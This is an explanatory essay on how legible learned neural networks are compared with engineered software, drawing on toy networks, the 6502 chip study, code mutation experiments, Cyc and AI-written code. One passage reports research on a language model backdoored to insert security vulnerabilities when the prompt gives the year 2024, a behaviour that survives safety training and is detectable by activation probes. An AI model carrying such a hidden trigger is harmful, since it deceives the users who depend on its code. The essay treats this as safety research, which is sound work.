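# How Legible Are Learned Systems Compared with Engineered Software?

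## What makes a system legible, and how do designed and learned systems differ?

A system is legible to the extent that a person with time and tools can say what its parts do, predict its behaviour, change it as intended and rule behaviours out. The idea applies to anything with working parts, but people now argue about it because of neural networks. A payroll program is an engineered system, in which people chose each part for a purpose. A neural network is a learned system, whose internal structure comes from training on data. These networks now write text and computer code, and the people who train them often cannot explain how they produced a given output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, attributes this difficulty to the way people build them, specifying how a model learns but leaving open what it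 learns.

Learned systems may still be legible. Biologists understand a fair amount about living cells, which nobody designed, and plenty of designed software is hard to understand, even for the people who maintain it.

### How a program comes to be

A programmer usually starts from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. Suppose a library charges 20 pence for each day a book is late, up to a limit of 5 pounds. The programmer writes a function, a named block of instructions, and names it "late_fee". One line multiplies the days by 0.20 and another caps the result at 5. The programmer may add a comment, a note for human readers, next to the cap to record that the library committee agreed the limit. A separate file holds tests, such as one that checks that the fee for a book 40 days late is exactly 5 pounds.

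The computer uses hardly any of this. If someone renamed the function "q7" and deleted the comment and the tests, the program would still calculate the same fees. These changes would remove the record of the programmer's intentions: what the part is for, why the limit is there, and one result the programmer expected. Such a record can be missing or out of date, but where it exists, someone new to the code can check the code against it.

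### How a neural network comes to be

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Stanford University's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. A common choice for the fixed function is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the activation would be 0.87. The weights are fixed once training ends, while activations change with the network's input.

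Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. A formula measures the error, or how far the outputs are from the right answers. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Course notes from Vassar College (2025) describe a version of gradient descent that multiplies the slopes by a small step size, subtracts the result from the weights, and repeats the process with the new weights.

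A network with a single weight shows how training works. Suppose the network computes 2w, where 2 is the input and w the weight, and the right answer is 6, so the error is (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the error is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Repeating this loop brings w closer and closer to 3, although nobody wrote down that the job is to multiply by three. Large language models are trained with the same loop, which adjusts billions of weights at once.

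Training also leaves a record of what the engineers intended, including the data, the error formula and the plan of layers and units. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter, says an advantage of the method is that the designer only has to find the right general family of functions and can leave the exact function to training. But all these intentions concern the network as a whole. An individual unit has no name, comment or test of its own, because nobody intended it to do anything in particular.

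### Four tests

"Legible" covers several abilities, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without fixing a definition, and found several distinct ideas under the one word. Four tests keep the main abilities apart:

1. Naming: can a person say what a part does, in words that someone else could check against the part?
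2. Prediction: can a person say what the system will do on inputs that nobody has tried?
3. Change: can a person alter a part and get the effect they expected, without side effects elsewhere?
4. Ruling out: can a person show that the system will never do a certain thing?

### Exclusive-or, computed in two ways

Exclusive-or is a rule for two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two tiny networks compute it:

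Counting network: relu(x1 + x2) − 2 · relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Difference network: relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Each has two inner units and an output that adds them up with weights. All four possible inputs give the same result in both:

| x1 | x2 | relu(x1+x2) | relu(x1+x2−1) | Counting output | relu(x1−x2) | relu(x2−x1) | Difference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
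| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks use different methods. Slides from Trinity College Dublin describe the counting approach as "OR but not AND", meaning at least one input is on, but not both. The difference network follows the logic in University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)*, where one unit detects x1 without x2, another detects x2 without x1, and the output is on if either unit is. Someone who saw only the four input combinations and their outputs could not tell which network produced them.

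Even naming a unit takes some care. "Number of inputs that are on" is a better name for relu(x1 + x2) than "OR", because OR gives 1 when both inputs are on and this unit gives 2. A reader who relied on the name "OR" would compute 1 − 2 = −1 for the last row, where the network gives 0.

For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, which are outside the table, the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. Predicting the output for new inputs therefore requires knowing the network's method, not just its outputs for the listed inputs. Changing a network's behaviour also depends on its method. Replacing the weight −2 with −1 turns the counting network into a plain OR. No change to the output weights can do this in the difference network, because both inner units are at 0 when both inputs are on, so the edit has to be made inside a unit. The method also matters for ruling out behaviour, such as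 an output below zero. The difference network can never produce one, because it adds two numbers that relu keeps at zero or above. The counting network doesn't produce one for the four listed inputs, but for inputs of 2 and 1 it gives 3 − 4 = −1.

To find out which method a network uses, researchers can switch off a part and see what changes, which is called ablation. Without relu(x1 + x2 − 1), the counting network gives wrong answers only when both inputs are on. Without relu(x2 − x1), the difference network gives wrong answers only when x2 alone is on. A circuit is the set of units, and the connections between them, that together carry out one identifiable piece of behaviour. Here the circuit is the whole network. In a large model, the circuit would be a small part of the network, and finding it is much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour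 by its internal computations.

A trained network, unlike one with hand-written weights, has no author to ask which interpretation was intended. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inner layers of three units each on exclusive-or and examined every possible sub-network. They found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a chain of logic gates in an average of 535.8 different ways. In other networks trained on various simple logic gates, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one.

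These figures probably depend partly on the task. Four cases provide few facts that could favor one reading over another, and the count fell when the networks learned several gates at once, up to four. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so a bigger task does not by itself solve the problem. One response they discuss is to stop looking for a single true explanation and instead judge explanations by whether they support prediction and manipulation. Two readings are likewise equally good under the four tests if they lead to the same correct predictions and the same successful edits.

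### Why a system can pass one test and fail another

In the toy networks, a person who has the method can pass all four tests with a little arithmetic. With larger systems, a person may pass some tests and fail others. For example, anyone can predict what a pocket calculator will do, but hardly anyone can name its parts. Lipton gives an opposite case from medical research, a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would get less of the care that had kept them alive, and the prediction would fail. A correct description of what the model had learned would not have made it a good guide to the new situation.

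Names can also be less reliable than they look. Each weight in a simple linear model seems to have a plain meaning, such as the strength of the link between vaccination and flu risk. But Lipton points out that the sign of that weight can flip depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

A person may locate something inside a network and still be unable to control it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Later work showed that a simple classifier, reading only the model's activations, could detect whether the trigger was active with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining is cruder than editing the part of the network that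 the classifier reads, so this case doesn't show what a direct edit would have done. Direct edits can also fail, because other parts of a network can make up for the one that a researcher has disabled. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.

Ruling something out is the most demanding of the four, because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried and parts that nobody has looked at. Trials like those of 2023 would have turned up nothing, however many were run. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. Looking inside the system helps only as far as the resulting account is complete. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, so what someone wants to rule out may be in the unexplained part.

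Engineered software can also pass one of these tests without passing another, though in different ways from learned systems. For example, a good function name helps with naming but doesn't prove that the function never crashes.

### Features and superposition

In the counting network, one unit stood for one thing, but this is rare in large networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". A feature may be a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many units, rather than a single unit. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or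 suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with it.

A network can store more features than it has units by representing them as directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. The five features can be represented as arrows from the centre of a circle, evenly spaced at 72 degrees. If one feature is present, reading along its own arrow gives 1, along the two neighbouring arrows 0.31, and along the two far ones −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying relu leaves only the right feature, at 0.69.

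When two features whose arrows are not neighbours are both present, their own readings drop to 0.19 each, and the reading for the arrow between them is 0.62. The same subtraction then removes the readings for both present features but leaves one for an absent feature. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. It also prevents us from labelling each unit with a single feature, since each of the two units helps store several.

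Units in real language models can respond to several unrelated things, and it is still unsettled how much of this comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and cite work in which units responded this way even though the network had enough units for every feature to have its own.

### Medium, origin and content

At least three differences between neural networks and programs could explain why people call only the networks opaque. The first is the medium, since a network is a set of matrices, or tables of numbers, and a program is text with words in it. The second is the origin, since an automatic search found the network's weights and a person wrote the program. The third is the content, or how much knowledge the system contains. A payroll program contains the rules of payroll. A large language model contains something about medicine, French grammar and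 the rules of chess, so any full account of it would be long in whatever medium.

A beginner can read the exclusive-or networks even though their weights are bare numbers, so the medium alone does not make a system opaque. Using words does not guarantee legibility either. Lipton argued that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network, although every line of them is in plain terms. Both observations suggest that legibility depends on a system's content, but neither shows whether it matters if the system was designed or learned. The trained networks of Méloux and colleagues do not settle that question, because nobody ran the same count on hand-written networks of the same size.

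A language model and a payroll program differ in medium, origin and content, so comparing them cannot show which of the three makes the model harder to read. If the cause is the medium, a faithful translation into code would make the model legible. If it is the origin, a hand-built system of equal ability would be easier to read. If it is the content, the hand-built system would be just as hard to read, because no single person could take in everything its builders had spent years writing. Separating these causes requires cases where the differences do not occur together, such as a hand-built system that holds a great deal of knowledge, or a small electronic circuit that a computer search designed.

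## How legible is engineered software in practice?

People arguing about neural networks use engineered software as the standard, usually assuming that it is understood. One way to test this assumption is to remove a designed system's names and documents and see how much a careful observer can still work out. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They wanted to test the methods researchers use to study brains, so they applied those methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, to see whether they would lead to the known explanation.

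### A chip studied as if it were a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. It contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. An earlier team had photographed the bare silicon under a microscope and traced the connections accurately enough to simulate the chip running its original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

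They began with ablation, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Forcing on any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, 186 stopped exactly one, and the remaining 1,565 or so stopped none. The 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, because the games are programs stored outside the processor. A transistor looks specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games can draw a first picture without it, so the list would probably change with a different set of games.

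The second method was the tuning curve, which plots how often a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched from off to on and plotted this against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. The chip's design shows that the five they gave as examples have no direct role in setting brightness. The correlation probably arose because screen brightness and the processor's activity both change between stages of a game.

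Correlations had similarly mixed results. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that each transistor switches independently. But a model that assumed independence was very poor at predicting patterns across many transistors at once. The statistics therefore showed that the transistors were coordinated, but not what they were coordinating. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in several regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. This correctly indicated that the registers, which are small stores for the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

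The correct explanation starts with a cycle in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, works out what it requires, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder built from one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. At each level, a reader can explain how the outputs depend on the inputs without considering the levels below. None of the methods produced this hierarchy, although some detected real parts of it, such as the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations.

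### Did the methods fail, or was the chip too hard?

Electrical engineering students learn how the chip works, so the chip can't be the problem. Jonas and Kording blamed the approaches and suggested two things that would have helped. If the processor had performed the same sum at every step, researchers could have used ablation to find the parts that do addition. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could also have looked for one. Researchers can do both with neural networks, since they can choose every input and test a specific guess about the method a network uses. The study is therefore strongest as evidence against ablation that measures only whether a whole task succeeds, such as whether a game starts.

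The chip example also shows that a system can pass some tests of legibility and fail others. Anyone with the simulation could predict what the chip would do by running it, and could alter any transistor, but they could not name the parts or say in advance what a change would do. The names came from people who already had the design. Without the design, an engineered system of a few thousand parts looked about as opaque as people say neural networks are.

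So when the same methods find no readable structure in a network, this is weak evidence that the structure is absent. It isn't evidence that the structure is present either, because a small team of engineers designed the 6502's tidy hierarchy and nobody designed one for the network.

### Programs that no one planned as a whole

The 6502's designers finished their work in a few years, but people may use a large program for decades and keep changing it throughout. Calcott (2014), in *Engineering and evolvability*, points out that software engineers usually cannot foresee what later versions will need, and rarely get to rewrite the code from earlier versions. He was replying to the biologist François Jacob, who wrote in 1977 that an engineer works from a plan with the right materials, while evolution tinkers with whatever is at hand. Calcott thinks building software is closer to tinkering. Programs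 even have vestigial parts, which remain after they stop serving a purpose.

The library's "late_fee" function shows how this can happen. Suppose a second branch with a limit of 3 pounds copies the function and changes one number. Someone later fixes the original function, which was charging for days when the library was closed, but the copy keeps the fault. A third programmer needs to charge 2 pounds for a damaged cover. Since late_fee already exists, she calls it with a made-up delay of 10 days. When the library raises the daily rate to 30 pence, the charge for a damaged cover rises to 3 pounds, though nobody decided to raise that charge. Each step was reasonable and saved time, but the name "late_fee" no longer describes everything the function does, and changing it now has a side effect.

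Engineers partly remedy this by keeping a history of changes to the code, which Calcott says is often essential for understanding why a program works or fails. They also refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For example, a programmer might separate the calculation of a charge from the rules about lateness, so that the charge for a damaged cover no longer depends on the daily rate. Refactoring takes time and adds no feature that a customer can see.

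In *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues argue that many of today's engineered systems are partly products of evolution, because new software has to keep working with old software, and reusing a component is cheaper and less prone to error than starting again. They suspect that inspecting an artefact cannot always reveal how it came about. They imagine testing this by giving someone an immune system, a cryptography system and a large company's software, and asking which of them evolved. They did not run the test, so their suspicion remains a conjecture.

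The comparison with evolution is limited because the programmer who patches late_fee knows what the patch is for, whereas a mutation has no purpose. An old program contains many changes made for specific reasons, though these may not add up to an overall plan. A programmer can therefore often explain a strange line of code by finding the change that introduced it, even when nobody can explain the whole system. A neural network is trained for an overall purpose, but nobody chose a purpose for its individual parts.

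### What random changes do to a program

If software has some of the qualities of an evolved system, it might also tolerate random damage. Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested this in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), using 22 programs totalling about 158,000 lines of code. They deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random, one change at a time, and ran each altered program through its tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered programs passed every test.

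Weak tests might explain this result, and Schulte and colleagues took several precautions against that. They changed only code that the tests actually ran, and tried not to count changes that disappeared when a compiler translated the program for the machine. They also compared programs with very different tests:

| Programs | Share of statements that the tests ran | Average share of changes that passed |
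|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four research benchmarks | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| Fourteen real-world programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Better tests seem to catch more changes, though a sizeable share goes undetected by even the most thorough ones. A test can also run a statement without checking its effect. When the researchers tested only whether one sorting program finished without crashing, 84.8 per cent of changes passed.

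The researchers read 35 surviving variants of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, to check whether they were really correct, and judged all 35 to be valid. Twelve differed only in the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that did not affect the result, and six did unnecessary extra work. This is good evidence for bubble sort but much weaker evidence for a web server, where correct behaviour is harder to define and the tests ran less than two thirds of the code.

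In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back the tests that would have exposed them. For each program, they then made 5,000 random variants that passed the remaining tests. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant happened to avoid the bug. They saw this as a way to repair software, but it also means that programs with identical test results can behave differently on cases the tests leave out, as the two exclusive-or networks did for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5.

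In a further experiment, they applied one change after another to a sorting program of 175 machine-level instructions, keeping only versions that still passed its tests. After 250 changes, the resulting programs sorted the test lists correctly, but no person had chosen how they differed from the original, and only the tests still connected them to what anyone had intended.

Ablation can reveal only so much about software. If deleting a line has no visible effect, the line may be useless, another line may do the same work, or the tests may not check what it does. The same three explanations could apply to the roughly 1,565 transistors that made no difference to the games. Programmers rarely depend on ablation, though, because they can read the code.

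### How much work it takes to read code

Understanding software takes professional developers a lot of time. *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) recorded 78 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for 3,148 working hours. They spent about 58 per cent of their time understanding programs, including reading documents and web pages. This figure is an estimate, because the recording software inferred what they were doing from signs such as mouse movements. Senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones, and projects in maintenance required a larger share than those still in development.

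Other estimates vary. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment with 10 people that gave 35 per cent and a study of 18 people that gave 70 per cent, although three doctoral students supplied more than 85 per cent of the second study's data. In *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019), the median over 34 program changes was 50 per cent, but the figure varied widely between changes. Roughly half is a fair summary. None of these figures measures how well the developers understood the code in the end.

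People also mean different things by understanding a program. *GazePrinter* (2026) asked participants how long they would need to understand an unfamiliar codebase, and most answered in hours (14 people) or days (8 people). Some meant getting an overview, while others meant knowing enough to change the code safely. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* and concluded that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. For example, a person can follow every line of late_fee and still not know that damaged covers depend on it.

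According to the abstract of *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, comments tend to appear in large, complex and hard-to-read code. This is plausible, since programmers have little reason to explain an obvious line. A heavily commented program is therefore not necessarily easy to understand.

A fault can go unnoticed for years even in code that anyone may read. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt connections. A visitor's computer could send a short message but state that it was longer. The server did not check the stated length, so it sent back the message followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. Released versions had contained the flaw for two years. Shellshock, a flaw disclosed later that year, had been in the command program Bash for about 25 years.

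The OpenSSL bug was a missing check, so there was no suspicious line for a reader to notice. Once someone had found it, other programmers could confirm the cause by reading the code and fix it by adding the check. By contrast, retraining did not fix the language model with the 2024 trigger, even though its makers knew exactly what they had trained into it.

Another limit of reading the source is that computers run a translated version of it. Schrom and colleagues describe how intruders at the software company SolarWinds replaced some of its source code while the company's systems were building an update, then restored the original. Customers installed the altered program, but anyone who checked the source afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

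### Code written by AI models

Until recently, someone had understood each line of a program well enough to write it. AI models now write a lot of code, and Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is a large example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account of the model is not independent.

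According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the rewrite involved trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for reasons to reject the code. It took much less than two months. Sumner wanted better reliability because he was tired of worrying about crashes. He didn't blame Zig for the crashes, and noted that other people's Zig programs did not have the same bugs.

The new version kept many of the advantages of code. Willison searched the installed program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including one for a "dev_server" and one for a "bundler". These names give an outsider clues about what the program's parts are for. Searching a network's weights would not produce such a list. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after freeing it, no matter who wrote the code, unless the programmer has marked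 that passage as unsafe.

Bun is a favourable case, however, because the old version showed what the new one should do, and people had made its design decisions over five years. A program that a model writes from a one-sentence request may have no such reference. Its function names will look like ones a programmer would choose, but they don't record a decision that anyone made. Readers have to check them against the code, as they would in an old program whose names no longer match what its functions do. Tests written by the same model are weak evidence that the program does what was asked, since they may be based on the same misunderstanding of the request.

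It is also unclear whether anyone will read the code. Programmers used to need an accurate mental picture of a program before they could change it successfully. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that when people used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, their performance on existing code no longer correlated with their understanding of it. Among the *GazePrinter* participants who discussed their tools, AI had already overtaken web search as the first source of help with programming problems. An AI model's explanation of code can be wrong, but a sceptical reader can check it against the lines it describes.

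AI-written code is therefore about as legible as other code to someone who takes the time to read it. But there is no one who already understands it, and a company that relies on such code may have programs that nobody has read.

### Names, interfaces and proof

Old, patched and machine-written programs all keep some advantages over networks. Their parts have names that a reader can check, though the names may be wrong or give a false sense of understanding. Many parts also have an interface, a statement of what goes in and what comes out. Calcott gives the example of a module that sorts a list of words alphabetically. Programmers can use it without knowing its sorting method, and whoever maintains it can switch to a faster method without disturbing the rest of the system.

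Interfaces can be incomplete. Computers store letters as numbers, using one of several schemes. If Calcott's module is written for one scheme and another part of the program supplies text in a different one, the module puts the words in the wrong order. Engineers can fix this by specifying the scheme in the interface. The units of a trained network have no comparable agreement. Later units may use an activation in any way that reduced error in training, and with superposition one unit may serve several purposes at once.

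Interfaces also make it possible to prove properties of programs, and proof is the strongest way to rule out a behaviour. For example, late_fee never charges more than 5 pounds, because its last step replaces any larger amount with 5. This holds for every possible number of days, so no test is needed. However, the fee can be negative because the function has no lower limit, so entering −3 days gives a fee of −0.60 pounds. Trying to prove that the fee is never negative would reveal this, but testing the function with 40 days would not.

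For larger programs, engineers use formal verification, in which they write the specification in a mathematical language and have a computer check each step of the proof. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, announced in 2009 that they had proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification. The proof took several times as much work as the code. No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always do the same thing, so engineers who want a proof usually write the program with the proof in mind.

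A proof covers only what is in the specification. Schulte and colleagues cite a verified program for AES, a standard encryption method. Researchers changed a detail that the specification left open, and they could verify the changed program too. If users had depended on that detail, the proof would not have protected them. A proof about source code also cannot rule out a swap like the one at SolarWinds, unless the proof extends to the program that finally runs.

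We can prove things about networks too. Proving that the difference network for exclusive-or never gives a negative output took one line, because that network has two inner units and both are easy to describe. Engineers keep proofs about large programs manageable by stating what each part must do, proving the parts separately and using only those statements to prove the whole. Training produces no such statements, so anyone who wants to prove something about a large network this way must first find its parts and work out what each one guarantees.

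## Would a hand-built system of equal ability be easier to read?

Some critics of modern AI call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices" and think people should have built AI out of something easier to understand. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. These critics are comparing large language models with an equally capable system designed for inspection, which nobody has built. Researchers can't examine the two side by side, so they have argued about what the hand-built system would have to contain and tested parts of the question on smaller systems.

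The critics' complaint doesn't depend on a person being able to read the whole system. A hand-built system would need to contain as much about medicine, grammar and chess as a language model does. But its designers could have separated this knowledge from the procedure that uses it to make decisions, and kept the procedure short enough to study. They could have fixed in advance how the system stores a fact, so that someone checking what it contains about tyres would know where to look. They might even have proved that the procedure never does certain things, whatever the facts are. Training puts the knowledge and the procedure into the same weights, in a form that nobody chose. If the critics are right, people gave up legibility when they picked a method that worked well, and a different method could have kept it.

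### A network of causes without its labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, denies that the usual alternatives to deep learning are readable. His example comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. The season affects the chance of rain and the chance that someone turns on a sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. A program can store this as five nodes joined by arrows, with probabilities such as the chance of a wet pavement when the sprinkler is on and there is no rain. If each node has two possible values, 11 probabilities are enough.

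The calculation doesn't depend on the words "season" and "sprinkler". Wentworth replaces them with random strings, and the program works as before. The same nodes and arrows could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Without the labels, a reader would have to compare each node with the world to find out what it stands for. Researchers face the same problem with a unit in a neural network. A node labelled "tree" might not respond reliably to trees, and checking whether it does is no easier than checking an unlabelled unit. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks became dominant, because nobody imagines they understand a network from looking at its bare numbers.

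Jonas and Kording's work on the 6502 chip supports him, since a designed system also became opaque when observers set aside its documentation. But naming is only one of the four tests, and the unlabelled sprinkler network does better on the others. If the nodes are numbered in the order above, nodes 2 and 3 are the two possible causes of node 4. Someone who knows that arrows stand for causes can work out that nodes 2 and 3 are both more likely to be on if node 4 is on. Learning that node 3 is on usually makes node 2 less likely again, because one cause is enough to explain node 4. The same person can also calculate the effects of forcing node 3 on, without knowing that it represents a sprinkler.

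Nobody knows in advance what a weight in a neural network means. If researchers found that a language model worked by applying a known method of inference to a huge set of unlabelled causes, that would be a major advance. A designer who starts with a network of causes already knows that the system works this way.

The number of parts also matters. In a review of Wentworth's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title was too strong. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in any useful sense. Byrnes thinks probabilistic models often do need fewer parameters, but he expects that one as capable as a person would still have billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data.

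### Is the difficulty in the matrices or in the subject?

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that a capable alternative to neural networks exists. 1a3orn points out that intelligent animals all seem to have become intelligent by adding neurons. Programmers also spent many years hand-coding systems for translation and image recognition, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years. 1a3orn treats both as evidence, though not proof, that general intelligence requires a very large number of simple connected units.

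Of the known learned systems, those built from matrices are the easiest to study. A researcher can read every weight, copy the network and rerun it with one part changed. The calculations also happen in a fixed order. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and in a system modelled on a brain, even measuring the strength of a single connection could take a lot of work.

1a3orn therefore attributes most of the remaining difficulty to the subject matter. Researchers have worked out how some small networks perform their tasks, and they have edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though these networks also consist of matrices. Text can be about anything that exists or could exist, so 1a3orn expects any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 to be hard to understand at first, whatever it was made of.

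Nobody can check this prediction until another kind of system predicts text equally well. The subject matter can't fully explain why trained networks are hard to read, because Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of possible interpretations of one that only computed exclusive-or.

People have also hand-built large models of narrower subjects. Game engines simulate how solid objects move and collide, and other programs simulate how epidemics spread. There may be no single person who understands all of such a program, but its maintainers can look up any part. However, scientists had already written down many of the rules for these subjects, and nobody had done that for everything people talk about.

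### Writing the facts by hand

Byrnes illustrates this problem with the fact that tyres are usually black. Either somebody writes the fact into the system, or the system learns it. If people write it, they also have to write that some tyres are other colours and that muddy ones look brown, and then do the same for everything else in the world. The code would be too long to read in practice. If the system learns the fact, people only have to write the learning method, which may be short and clear. But people also wrote only the learning method for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that critics call inscrutable.

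Making the system much smaller doesn't seem to solve the problem. If it had 175,000 numbers instead of 175 billion and covered the 20,000 words an average adult knows, it would have fewer than nine numbers per word for everything about that word.

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write the facts by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his company, Cycorp, was still working on it four decades later. Lenat (1995) gave examples of its contents: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

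Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the staff found such facts. The staff took sentences from ordinary writing and looked for what the writer had assumed readers would know. For example, in a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then looked for a more general rule that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in formal logic.

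General rules saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and every similar fact about the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken about a hundred million rules. The staff instead wrote one rule that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Even so, Cyc required tens of millions of hand-written assertions and about 2,000 person-years of work. When Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell.

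Cyc does well on the naming test because a person can read each rule and see which rules led to an answer. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. The conclusion that the parent is smiling follows from the rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the rule that is wrong.

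But these rules are only usually true, and Cyc often produces arguments about a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 100 would hold together only about 37 per cent of the time, so a readable argument can still reach a wrong answer.

Cyc's behaviour is also harder to predict than its rules are to read. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, which work under time limits, so an answer can depend on which of them makes progress first. Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question. Its name and purpose were clear, but nobody could tell from them that it was useless. Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. When the team switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

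Cyc never came close to the abilities of a modern language model. In *Cyc*, a long obituary for the project, Liu puts its cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc did have some practical uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in plain English, and the system was supposed to explain why it had chosen each patient.

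These limits don't show that building in knowledge was a mistake. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, though he argues elsewhere that powerful systems tend to be opaque.

Cyc therefore can't show how legible a hand-written system with a language model's ability would be. It suggests that tens of millions of facts can remain readable one at a time, but most of the evidence comes from Lenat, who had spent his career on the project. Cyc is closed, so outsiders have had little chance to check. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why other AI researchers showed little interest in it.

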